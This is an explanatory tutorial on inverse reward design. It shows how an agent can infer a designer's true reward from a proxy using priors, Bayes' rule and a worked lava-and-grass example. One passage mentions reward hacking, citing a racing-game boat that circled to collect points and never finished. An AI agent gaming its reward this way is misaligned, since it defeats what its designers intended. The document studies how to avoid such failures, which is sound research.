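# Inferring the intended reward from a proxy reward: priors, posteriors and the use of uncertainty

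## The problem: a written reward is evidence of what its designer wanted

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring what the designer of an artificial agent wanted from the reward function the designer wrote and the setting in which the designer tested it. A reward function assigns numbers to situations, and the agent acts to collect the largest total it can. Designers write these functions with particular situations in mind, so when the agent meets a different kind of situation, the course of action with the highest total may be one the designer would never have wanted. In inverse reward design, the agent therefore treats the written function as evidence about the designer's aims rather than as the definition of those aims.

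*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and gave its standard example. Alice, an engineer, builds a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and uses its output in a function that rewards the robot for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot comes to a patch of lava. The training data contained nothing like lava, so the perception system's output is meaningless, the reward computed from it is arbitrary, and the robot may well drive straight in. The paper's conference abstract gives a more ordinary example, in which a reward that produces sensible driving on clean roads makes a car go too fast on snow.

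Alice's function was good for lawns and paths. It is a *proxy reward*, the function she wrote. The *true reward* expresses what she wants in every situation, including those with lava, and the robot does not know it. Alice checked the robot's behaviour in a *training environment* without lava, and the robot later acts in a *test environment* that has some. She could add a penalty for lava, but she would have to think of lava first, along with everything else the robot might encounter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a method that does not depend on the designer's foresight. Their robot uses a record of where its designer tested it to work out which parts of the proxy to trust.

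### States, rewards and Bayes' rule

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position on a map of square cells. An *action* is a move available in that state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state at each time step. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The theory of these processes covers how to act given a reward function, but not where that function comes from. A *world model* is a Markov decision process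 without the reward function.

Most of the work on inverse reward design uses linear rewards. The designer picks some *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells crossed, and gives each one a *weight*. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight:

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

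Here is the lava story with invented numbers. Suppose Alice's proxy gives 10 points for reaching the target, takes off 1 for each step and takes off 2 more for each grass cell. For simplicity, suppose also that the robot can count lava cells, and that Alice left their weight at zero because she never thought about lava. The last column shows the totals under the same reward, except that it takes off 20 points for each lava cell.

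| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Lava cells | Total, lava at 0 | Total, lava at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map, across the lawn | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training map, round by the path | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Test map, across the lava | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | −34 |
| Test map, round by the path | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On the training map both functions send the robot round by the path. On the test map the proxy sends it across the lava.

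The remaining tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. Let $r$ be a candidate for the true reward and $e$ the evidence. Then

$$P(r \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(e)}.$$

The *prior* $P(r)$ is the probability of the candidate before the evidence. The *likelihood* $P(e \mid r)$ is the probability of seeing this evidence if the candidate is correct, and the result, $P(r \mid e)$, is the *posterior*. The term $P(e)$ is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior sum to one, so it drops out of a comparison between two of them:

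$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid e)}{P(r_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid r_1)}{P(e \mid r_2)} \cdot \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

If the evidence is equally probable under both candidates, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the evidence does not change their relative probabilities.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalised the idea that someone has to choose the reward function and can choose it well or badly. In a setting taken from evolution, they separated the reward, which drives an agent's learning, from a *fitness function*, which scores the agent's whole life from outside. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across some distribution of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function. In one simulation, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water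 in another. It gained fitness only for time spent not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best purely hunger-based reward also penalised thirst, although water added nothing to fitness directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the general reason. A reward that copies fitness is among the options, so the best option can never do worse than that reward, and it can do better when the agent learns imperfectly.

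In that work the reward deliberately differs from the real objective to make up for the agent's limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept this separation between reward and objective, but in their version the designer is the one with limits. Their *reward design problem* has four parts: a true reward $r^*$, a world model $\tilde M$ in which the designer expects the agent to act, a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the agent behaves when given any of them. The designer must pick a proxy that leads the agent to earn a high total under $r^*$ in $\tilde M$. Designers are fallible, so they solve this problem only approximately.

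*Inverse reward design* (IRD) runs the problem backwards. The agent has the designer's answer and has to recover the question. It starts from these ingredients:

- the candidate true rewards, $\mathcal R$, one of which is supposed to be correct;
- the proxies that were available to the designer, $\tilde{\mathcal R}$;
- the training environment, $\tilde M$, as a world model;
- the agent model, $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent acts on proxy $\tilde r$ in the training environment;
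- the observed proxy, $\tilde r$, which the designer in fact wrote.

With a prior over $\mathcal R$, the output is a posterior $P(r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing the true reward *implicitly*, which explains why she might write down a different one. Alice can tell good driving from bad when she sees it without being able to write out the rule. For the same reason, the set of rewards the designer can write down need not match the set of candidates for what she wanted. She may have had only a few crude features to write with, while the candidates can be richer.

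The most doubtful ingredient is probably the set of proxies Alice could have chosen. The agent sees the function she wrote but not the ones she passed over. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that whenever the options behind a piece of feedback are unstated, the agent may assume the wrong ones and draw worse conclusions about the reward.

Current work on other questions uses the same framing. In *RDA* (2026), an automated system writes the reward function, an instruction in text or video takes the place of the true reward, and a score measures how well the resulting behaviour fits the instruction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as a random variable that the agent does not know and that a proxy approximates. The proxy can come from a designer's choices between pairs of trajectories rather than from a handwritten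 formula.

### The assumption that connects the proxy to the true reward

To use Bayes' rule the agent needs a likelihood, that is, the probability that a designer who wanted $r$ would write $\tilde r$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get it from a single assumption. A designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. (The formula they use for this, with a number called beta for how reliable the designer is, belongs to the modelling of the designer.)

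The assumption requires only that the designer had a fair idea of what the agent would do in the environment where they checked its behaviour, and preferred good results to bad. It assumes nothing about other environments, and the proxy's weights need not resemble the true ones. It does not hold for a designer who copied a reward function from another project without ever running it, or for one with a consistent blind spot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic bias.

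They compare the inference to the way people understand each other in conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are. The words do not strictly imply this, but the listener reasons that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The agent should interpret a reward function the same way, by considering what other proxies would have led to in the training environment and why the designer might have preferred this one.

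### What the training environment leaves open

Under this assumption, a candidate true reward affects the likelihood only through the totals it gives to trajectories in the training environment. The two functions in the table, one with lava at 0 and the other at −20, give identical totals to every trajectory on the training map because none of them crosses lava. A designer who held either function would have the same reasons for choosing any given proxy, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Alice's choice therefore leaves the odds between the two functions the same as they were in the prior.

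The proxy does give evidence about grass. On the training map, the path beats the lawn only if the penalty for a grass cell is more than two thirds of a point, with the other numbers held fixed. A designer who minded grass less than that would have wanted the robot to go straight across, and would have been less likely to write a proxy that sends it round. The proxy therefore narrows the range of plausible grass weights but leaves the uncertainty about the lava weight unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress this difference. A robot that was equally uncertain about every weight would have no more reason to hesitate at lava than at grass. It needs to be more uncertain about some weights than others, and the training environment determines which ones.

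The same proxy can support a different conclusion if the training environment changes. Suppose Alice had tested the robot on the second map, watched it roll across two cells of lava, and kept the weight at zero. A designer who thought lava was ruinous would probably not have done that, so the proxy would now be fairly strong evidence that lava is harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the principle a little more broadly: the agent should count two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training. This is exactly true only if the two were equally likely beforehand, because the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. They must also agree on more than the best route. Two candidates can both favour the path but differ over how bad the lawn is, and therefore over how bad it would have been to write some other proxy. The lava case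 avoids this second problem because the candidates agree completely in training.

The same reasoning applies to *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats its purpose. One example is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. In the races a designer has in mind, points and winning go together, so rewarding either one produces much the same driving. The designer's choice to reward points is therefore poor evidence that they wanted points rather than wins.

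A reward that gives 20 for each lava cell also agrees with Alice's proxy on every training trajectory, so it keeps whatever probability the prior gave it. The proxy therefore carries no information about whether lava is good or bad, and a robot that steers round lava does so because of its prior or its attitude to risk.

### How this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring a reward from a person's behaviour was already an established problem in 2017, called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. It identifies the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour equally well. Later versions assign probabilities across the whole set. For example, *Q-based Variational Inverse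 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to infer a posterior over rewards from pairs of a state and the action an expert took in it.

In IRD, Alice writes a reward function instead of demonstrating the task, and the robot observes that function. Jeon and colleagues describe both demonstrations and reward design as choices. A demonstrator chooses among possible trajectories, and the agent can score the chosen one directly under any candidate reward. A designer chooses among proxy rewards, and the agent can score a proxy only after working out which trajectories it would lead to in the training environment.

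A written reward function is less informative than it looks beside a demonstration. A demonstration on the training map contains nothing about lava, whereas Alice's function gives lava a value of zero, and a robot that takes the function literally will act on that value. IRD discards the value and keeps only the behaviour that the function produces where Alice checked it. This makes IRD similar enough to IRL that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could approximate it by giving the proxy's training behaviour to an IRL method as if it were a set of demonstrations. IRD also shares IRL's degeneracy, in that many rewards fit the training behaviour equally well. This is useful here because the robot can detect the problem from those rewards' disagreement about lava.

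### The steps of the task

For an agent that has a proxy and a description of its training environment, the work runs in this order:

1. Choose the candidate true rewards and a prior over them. If no candidate treats lava differently from dirt, nothing later can put that right.
2. Write down a *designer model*, which gives the probability that a designer with each candidate true reward would choose each available proxy. This is the likelihood.
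3. Compute the posterior. The likelihood involves a comparison with the other proxies, and each of those requires the agent to solve a planning problem, so exact computation is rarely feasible.
4. Measure the *spread* in each state of the test environment, meaning how much the candidates in the posterior disagree about its reward. A wide spread marks a state where the proxy is not to be trusted.
5. Plan with the posterior. Maximising the average reward would ignore the spread, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used *risk-averse planning*, which favours actions that turn out acceptably even under unfavourable candidates.
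6. Gather more evidence where the spread matters. A cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be the way out.

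## Choosing the candidate rewards and the prior

Before the robot can learn from Alice's proxy, someone has to decide which reward functions are candidates and how probable each one is. The choice of candidates limits what the robot can conclude. The probabilities matter most for whatever Alice did not test, because the proxy provides no evidence there to correct them.

### Candidate sets that leave out the true reward

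Under Bayes' rule, a candidate with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the evidence. The candidates with nonzero prior probability form the *support* of the prior. A candidate set is *misspecified* if it does not contain the true reward. More evidence does not fix this, because the posterior concentrates on whichever candidates in the set best predict the designer's choices.

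Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect their method to perform well unless the prior gives weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it. They imagine a robot that registers terrain only as RGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. A linear reward is then a weighted sum of these three amounts, and no choice of weights is likely to represent what Alice thinks of grass, dirt and lava.

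Some invented colours show how badly this can go. Let dirt be (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), grass (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and lava (1.0, 0, 0.2). Lava's colour is exactly twice dirt's minus grass's, so every linear reward satisfies

$$r(\text{lava}) - r(\text{dirt}) = r(\text{dirt}) - r(\text{grass}).$$

Alice's proxy is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, but every linear candidate that ranks dirt above grass also ranks lava above dirt by the same margin. The robot would become sure that lava is the best of the three surfaces without ever having seen lava. A separate indicator for each terrain removes this constraint. A longer description of each cell can also remove it. In their harder experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 observed numbers per cell and no lava indicator. With 50 weights, a candidate can penalise lava while valuing dirt and grass as before.

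*Active Inverse Reward Design* directly tests a misspecified set of candidate rewards. The simulated designer's true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for products of features as well as terms for the features themselves. The designer answered a series of questions by choosing among linear proxies. When the inference allowed quadratic candidates, the posterior led to good behaviour in new environments. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the posterior had low entropy, meaning it was nearly certain, but it was wrong and regret in the test environments was high. This failure is especially bad for a method that relies on noticing its own uncertainty, because a narrow posterior gives the robot no reason to slow down or ask.

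The quadratic result is also encouraging, because the designer never had to write a quadratic function. Choices among linear proxies were informative enough.

In the experiments, the designer's true reward came from the same space as the candidates, which favored the method because the support was right by construction. That space held a million sampled candidates, each with 20 weights in the linear case. Twenty weights have $2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million, possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so a million samples give roughly one candidate per pattern. A real designer's reward would fall somewhere between the samples, and the gaps are far larger with hundreds of quadratic terms.

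The most permissive choice gives each state its own reward, unrelated to the others, but then nothing the robot learns about one patch of dirt applies to the next. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) allow in general for a separate reward for every state-action pair, but their illustrative gridworld has only three unknown rewards, one each for mud, water and lava. Because all lava cells share one reward, a single demonstration can teach the agent about all of them. This requires the agent to recognise lava as a category, which Alice's robot may be unable to do.

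### What the usual priors assume

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first Bayesian treatment of learning rewards from demonstrations, and their list of priors is still a good place to start. With no other information they treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, and they choose its shape to suit the problem:

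- If nothing is known, they suggest a uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward considered possible. Without such a limit, they suggest an *improper* prior, which gives every real number the same density and so has no finite total.
- If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplacian distribution centred on zero. The Laplacian has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, which is why people use it for sparse rewards.
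- For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the low and high ends of the range. The formula they print is symmetrical, so taken literally it makes high rewards as common as low ones.

Uniform priors are a common default. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses one and notes that other priors could encode knowledge about the domain or the demonstrator. *Active Inverse Reward Design* samples its weight vectors uniformly from −9 to 9 and gives each sample equal probability. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) assumes that the proxies a designer could write have weights in the unit hypercube, with each weight between 0 and 1. The paper does not assume this about the true reward, but it is a tempting default for both.

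The table applies four of these distributions to a single weight. The Gaussian and Laplacian have a standard deviation of 5, an arbitrary choice that makes them about as wide as the uniform distribution from −9 to 9. The last column uses the lava penalty of 20 from Alice's example.

| Prior on one weight | Average | Chance that it is negative | Chance that it is within 0.5 of zero | Chance that it is −20 or lower |
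|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −9 to 9 | 0 | 50% | 6% | none |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | none | 50% | none |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | 0 | 50% | 8% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Laplacian, standard deviation 5 | 0 | 50% | 13% | 1 in 570 |

The range from 0 to 1 rules out penalties unless the designer codes unpleasant features with a minus sign. That may be fine for features the designer has thought about, but not for unanticipated ones such as lava. Compared with the Gaussian, the Laplacian makes any given feature more likely to be irrelevant, and also about 55 times more likely to be ruinous. The Laplacian therefore seems better for a robot that may meet rare catastrophes, though the numbers depend heavily on the standard deviation, which someone also has to choose.

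The zeros in the last column depend on scale. The first prior rules out a weight of −20 only if the other weights stay at Alice's values. Multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number does not change how it orders trajectories, and Ramachandran and Amir use this to rescale rewards without changing the optimal policy. Dividing all of Alice's weights by 2.5 would bring lava to −8 and the target to 4, both within range.

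Scale matters when the robot averages over several candidates. Suppose one candidate puts the path ahead of the lawn by 4 points, another puts the lawn ahead by 1, and the two are equally probable. On average the path wins by 1.5. Multiplying the second candidate by 10 doesn't change how it orders the two routes, but on average the lawn now wins by 3. In the usual designer model beta multiplies the reward, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the likelihood unchanged. The prior therefore has to fix a common scale. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) resolves the same ambiguity between the size of the rewards and the reliability of the person by using a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are non-negative and sum to one.

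Methods described without a prior often use one implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this kind of result to five more algorithms. Four of them correspond to a uniform prior, and the fifth, maximum margin planning, corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

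### A feature that never varies keeps its prior

The lava example suggested that the proxy says nothing about features missing from the training environment. The general result takes a few lines to derive. Let $v$ be the weight of one feature and $u$ the weights of all the others. Suppose that this feature has the same value $c$ on every trajectory in the training environment. For lava $c$ is zero, but a doorway that every route must pass through exactly once would do as well. The true reward of a trajectory is then

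$$r(\xi) = u^\top \phi_u(\xi) + v\,c .$$

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so it cannot make the behaviour produced by one proxy better or worse than the behaviour produced by another. The designer model in IRD depends only on such comparisons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features in training leaves the posterior unchanged, and here that means the constant $c$ might as well be zero. The likelihood is therefore flat in $v$:

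$$P(\tilde r \mid u, v, \tilde M) = P(\tilde r \mid u, \tilde M).$$

Put this into Bayes' rule, write the prior as $P(u)\,P(v \mid u)$, and integrate over $u$:

$$P(v \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) = \int P(v \mid u)\, P(u \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\, du .$$

If the prior treats the weights as independent, $P(v \mid u)$ is just $P(v)$ and comes out of the integral. What remains integrates to one, so

$$P(v \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) = P(v).$$

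The posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. Its average, width and tails are whatever somebody specified before Alice wrote anything, and testing more proxies in the same environment changes none of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* also lists this among its limitations. Under the improper prior, the lava weight has no proper posterior distribution and its spread is infinite.

A prior symmetric around zero gives an unknown terrain an average reward of zero. In Alice's example, the route across the lava earns 6 points before any reward or penalty for its two lava cells, and the detour earns 2. A robot that maximises average reward therefore expects 6 points from the lava route and drives across, as it would have done by taking the proxy literally. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 would be worse, because it raises the expected total to 7. The robot takes the detour only if the prior mean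 for a lava cell is below −2. A designer could set the mean that low on the view that unfamiliar things are usually bad, but the resulting caution would come entirely from that view. The alternative is to keep the mean at zero and use the width of the distribution when planning.

The result also covers features that vary only together. In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot two sensors that agreed about every cell in training but disagreed about lava. If two features are always equal in training, the reward there depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$, and the likelihood is flat in the difference, $w_1 - w_2$. The proxy may determine the sum quite precisely, but a reward that relies wholly on one sensor fits the evidence as well as one that relies wholly on the other. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal width, their sum and difference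 are also independent, so learning about the sum leaves the difference with its prior distribution.

Unlike the exact posterior, an approximation does not necessarily return to the prior where data are missing. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network to represent the posterior, and in continuous environments it compares the network's output with the prior only at particular states. The paper therefore recommends adding states from outside the expert's demonstrations to this comparison, because uncertainty is most useful in states the expert never visited.

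### Letting known features inform unknown ones

If the prior correlates the weights, $P(v \mid u)$ no longer reduces to $P(v)$, and what the robot learns about grass can change its estimate for lava. The Gaussian case is easy to work out. Let the grass weight $u$ and the lava weight $v$ have prior means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$, standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$, and correlation $\rho$. If the evidence brings the grass weight to a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the lava weight moves to

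$$\text{mean} = \mu_v + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_u}\,(m - \mu_u), \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma_v^2(1-\rho^2) + \rho^2\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_u^2}\,s^2 .$$

Suppose the prior gives the grass and lava weights means of zero, standard deviations of 5 and a correlation of 0.6, and Alice's proxy brings the grass weight to −2 with a standard deviation of 1. The lava weight then has a mean of −1.2, and its standard deviation shrinks from 5 to about 4. Because the likelihood is still flat in the lava weight, this shift comes entirely from the prior assumption that designers who dislike grass tend to dislike lava as well. The shift is too small to stop the average robot from crossing, since it still expects 3.6 points from doing so.

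A wrong correlation in the prior can do similar harm. If the prior links the reward for lava to the reward for the target, perhaps because both are bright, then evidence that the target is valuable makes the robot expect a higher reward from lava. That evidence also reduces the variance of lava's reward, whether or not the correlation is right, so the robot becomes less hesitant.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) gives the rewards of all states a joint Gaussian prior, which it calls subjective. The mean represents the initial belief about the rewards, and the covariance matrix represents the confidence in that belief. A *Gaussian process* extends this to any number of states by computing the correlation between each pair from their similarity. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) reviews this approach, in which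 the estimated reward is the expected value of the process given noisy observations. With a typical similarity measure, a terrain unlike anything in training has correlations near zero with the training terrains, so its reward remains almost as uncertain as it was under the prior. A terrain that resembles dirt gets much of its estimated reward from dirt's. This is sensible if terrains that look alike have similar rewards, but it can be dangerous when they don't, as with thin ice that looks like solid ice.

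There is some evidence that building well-chosen correlations between rewards into the prior helps. Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. Neighbouring states in such a game often have related rewards. For example, whether the door is locked hardly matters once the agent has the treasure. They encoded this with an Ising prior, based on a physics model that links the values of neighbouring sites, and it recovered the rewards significantly better than independent uniform or Gaussian priors. But they knew how the games worked when they chose the prior, so the test shows the value of correct domain knowledge and gives little evidence about how well a guessed correlation would work.

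Such knowledge can also come from other tasks. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* treats the rewards and policies in several tasks as draws from one unknown distribution and infers that distribution from all the demonstrations together. For Alice, earlier robots that had worked near lava could supply a mean and a width for the prior on the lava weight, which her own training map could not. A language model's estimate of how people feel about lava would also inform this prior, and somebody would have to decide how much to trust it. Recent methods leave this decision to the user. Bajgar and colleagues and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both take the prior as given.

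### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that Occam's razor, a general preference for simple explanations, cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes the person makes. If they are right, it cannot replace this knowledge about particular terrains either.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is the procedure, rational or otherwise, that turns a reward into a policy. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find the right pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Without further assumptions any reward will do, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$. So they add a simplicity prior, which favours pairs that a short computer program can generate. The trouble is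 that some absurd pairs are very simple:

- a planner that ignores its reward and follows $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whatever gives the most immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that seeks the least immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

Each of these pairs needs only a few more instructions than a program for $\pi$. No pair that yields $\pi$ can be much simpler than such a program, since running the pair's planner on its reward produces $\pi$. These pairs are therefore among the simplest, at least in any reasonable programming language. Every pair $(p, R)$ also has a reversed pair $(-p, -R)$, which describes somebody who wants exactly the opposite and pursues it backwards. The two pairs produce identical behavior and are about equally complex.

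Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of the person, is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, people disagree within and between cultures about what counts as rational, and a very long search has found no simple formula.

This conjecture can be disputed. If human behaviour really does come from goals and biases, the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. A similar argument would also seem to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since one could put the entire history of the universe into either, and few physicists would accept that conclusion. The analogy is limited because all the pairs predict the observed behaviour equally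 well, so a wrong split does no harm to somebody who only wants predictions, but it can be disastrous for an agent that goes on to maximise the reward. The objection also doesn't apply to the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the sensible pair however complex that turns out to be, so the narrower conclusion that simplicity alone is not enough still looks sound.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for the missing beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope a few will be enough, because people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes and so must share some of these assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines whether a system can learn such mistakes from data.

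IRD already contains a strong assumption of this kind. A designer who wanted the robot to trample the lawn, and who reliably picked the worst proxy for that purpose, could have written the same function as Alice. The robot dismisses this possibility because it models designers as preferring proxies that work. No simplicity prior over rewards could replace this assumption.

### Testing a prior before relying on it

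A prior over weights is hard to judge from the numbers, but easier to judge from the behaviour it implies. A designer can draw some reward functions from the prior, solve the planning problem for each in a few familiar environments, and look at the resulting routes.

Here we fix the target and step weights at Alice's values and draw only the other weights from the prior. On her training map, the robot goes round the lawn when the grass weight is below −2/3. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 never produces such a weight, so it rules out the behaviour that Alice saw and approved. On the test map, the robot crosses the lava when the lava weight is above −2, which happens in 61% of samples from the uniform prior between −9 and 9, 66% from the Gaussian and 72% from the Laplacian. All three priors therefore imply that most of the designers Alice can imagine would send a robot over unknown ground to save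 four steps. If she finds that absurd, she should change the prior before running any inference.

It also helps to repeat the inference under a second prior. Choi and Kim used an example with five states in a row, where the best policy is always to head for the large reward at the right-hand end. They supplied the correct action in every state and left only the rewards of the two end states unknown. Acting on the posterior mean still led to a wrong action in one state with Gaussian priors centred on the true values, and in two states with a uniform prior.

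In one of Choi and Kim's larger gridworlds, which had 36 unknown weights, replacing a uniform prior with a Gaussian one cut the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83, but the reward lost by acting on them hardly changed, going from 0.13 to 0.16. The Gaussian had an unfair advantage because the true weights were drawn from it. Even so, the demonstrations seem to have determined most of what mattered in that world, so the prior mainly affected the remaining weights. Choi and Kim measured the loss on the task that the demonstrations came from, and those remaining weights might matter a great deal in a new environment.

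If an estimate changes little when Alice's robot switches priors, her proxy probably helped determine it, as it should for the grass weight. The proxy has little or no influence on an estimate that changes with the prior, like the lava weight. Agreement between two priors is reassuring only if they have different supports. In the colour example, every prior over linear rewards implies that lava is better than dirt once the robot knows that dirt is better than grass. The second run therefore needs some candidates that the first left out, such as quadratic rewards or a separate weight for unfamiliar ground.

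## Modelling how the designer chose the proxy, with a posterior worked out by hand

The designer model supplies the likelihood for Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the probability of a proxy rise exponentially with the true reward that its behaviour earns in training. If $w$ stands for the weights of a candidate true reward and $\tilde w$ for the weights of the proxy, their designer model is

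$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{w' \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(w')\big).$$

The vector $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ holds the average feature totals, such as steps taken and grass cells crossed, that the agent collects in training when it acts on $\tilde w$. Its dot product with $w$ is the expected true reward of that behaviour if the designer wanted $w$. The proxy's weights affect this reward only through the behaviour they produce.

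### The parts of the formula

The averages in $\tilde\phi$ come from the agent model, which represents what the designer expected the robot to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "soft" agent that takes each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w^\top \phi(\xi))$, so it usually chooses a good trajectory but sometimes a worse one. Ratner and colleagues assume instead that the robot follows the best trajectory under its proxy, which makes the arithmetic easier.

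Beta sets how strongly designers favour proxies that lead to high true reward. When beta is zero, a designer is equally likely to write any available proxy. As beta goes to infinity, the designer always picks one of the best. For values in between, each extra point of true reward multiplies a proxy's probability by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 when beta is 1.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as follows. Suppose we know only that the average reward of the designer's choice is within some margin of the best possible. Of all the distributions over choices that fit this description, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the margin. Its beta is lower when the margin is wider.

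The *normaliser* $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of all the available proxies sum to one. Unlike the term $P(e)$ in Bayes' rule, it depends on the candidate $w$, so it does not cancel when the agent compares two candidates. To compute it, the agent must know which proxies the designer could have written.

### A posterior for grass and lava

A smaller version of Alice's problem has few enough candidates to work through on paper. Each step gives a reward of −1. On the training map, route A takes 4 steps and crosses 2 grass cells, while route B takes 6 steps and crosses no grass. Neither route crosses lava. The true weight of a grass cell is either 0 or −3, and that of a lava cell is −10, 0 or +10. The six possible reward functions are equally likely under the prior, and Alice could have written any of them as her proxy. She wrote the one with grass at −3 and lava at 0. The robot takes the best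 route under its proxy, and beta is 1.

Under a proxy with grass at −3, route A totals −10 and route B totals −6, so the robot takes B. Under a proxy with grass at 0, route A totals −4 and the robot takes A. The lava weight doesn't affect the choice, so three of the six proxies lead to each route.

Suppose that Alice really does mind grass. Proxies that lead to B then earn her −6 and proxies that lead to A earn her −10, so the probability that she writes the observed proxy is

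$$\frac{e^{-6}}{3e^{-6} + 3e^{-10}} = 0.327.$$

If she does not mind grass, route B still earns −6, but route A now earns −4:

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{3e^{-6} + 3e^{-4}} = 0.040.$$

The two grass weights started out equally likely, so the posterior probability of −3 is 0.892, which is 0.327 divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. Neither likelihood depends on the true lava weight.

| | Before the proxy | After the proxy |
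|---|---|---|
| Probability that grass is −3 | 0.5 | 0.892 |
| Probability that grass is 0 | 0.5 | 0.108 |
| Probability of each lava weight | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Standard deviation of the grass weight | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation of the lava weight | 8.16 | 8.16 |

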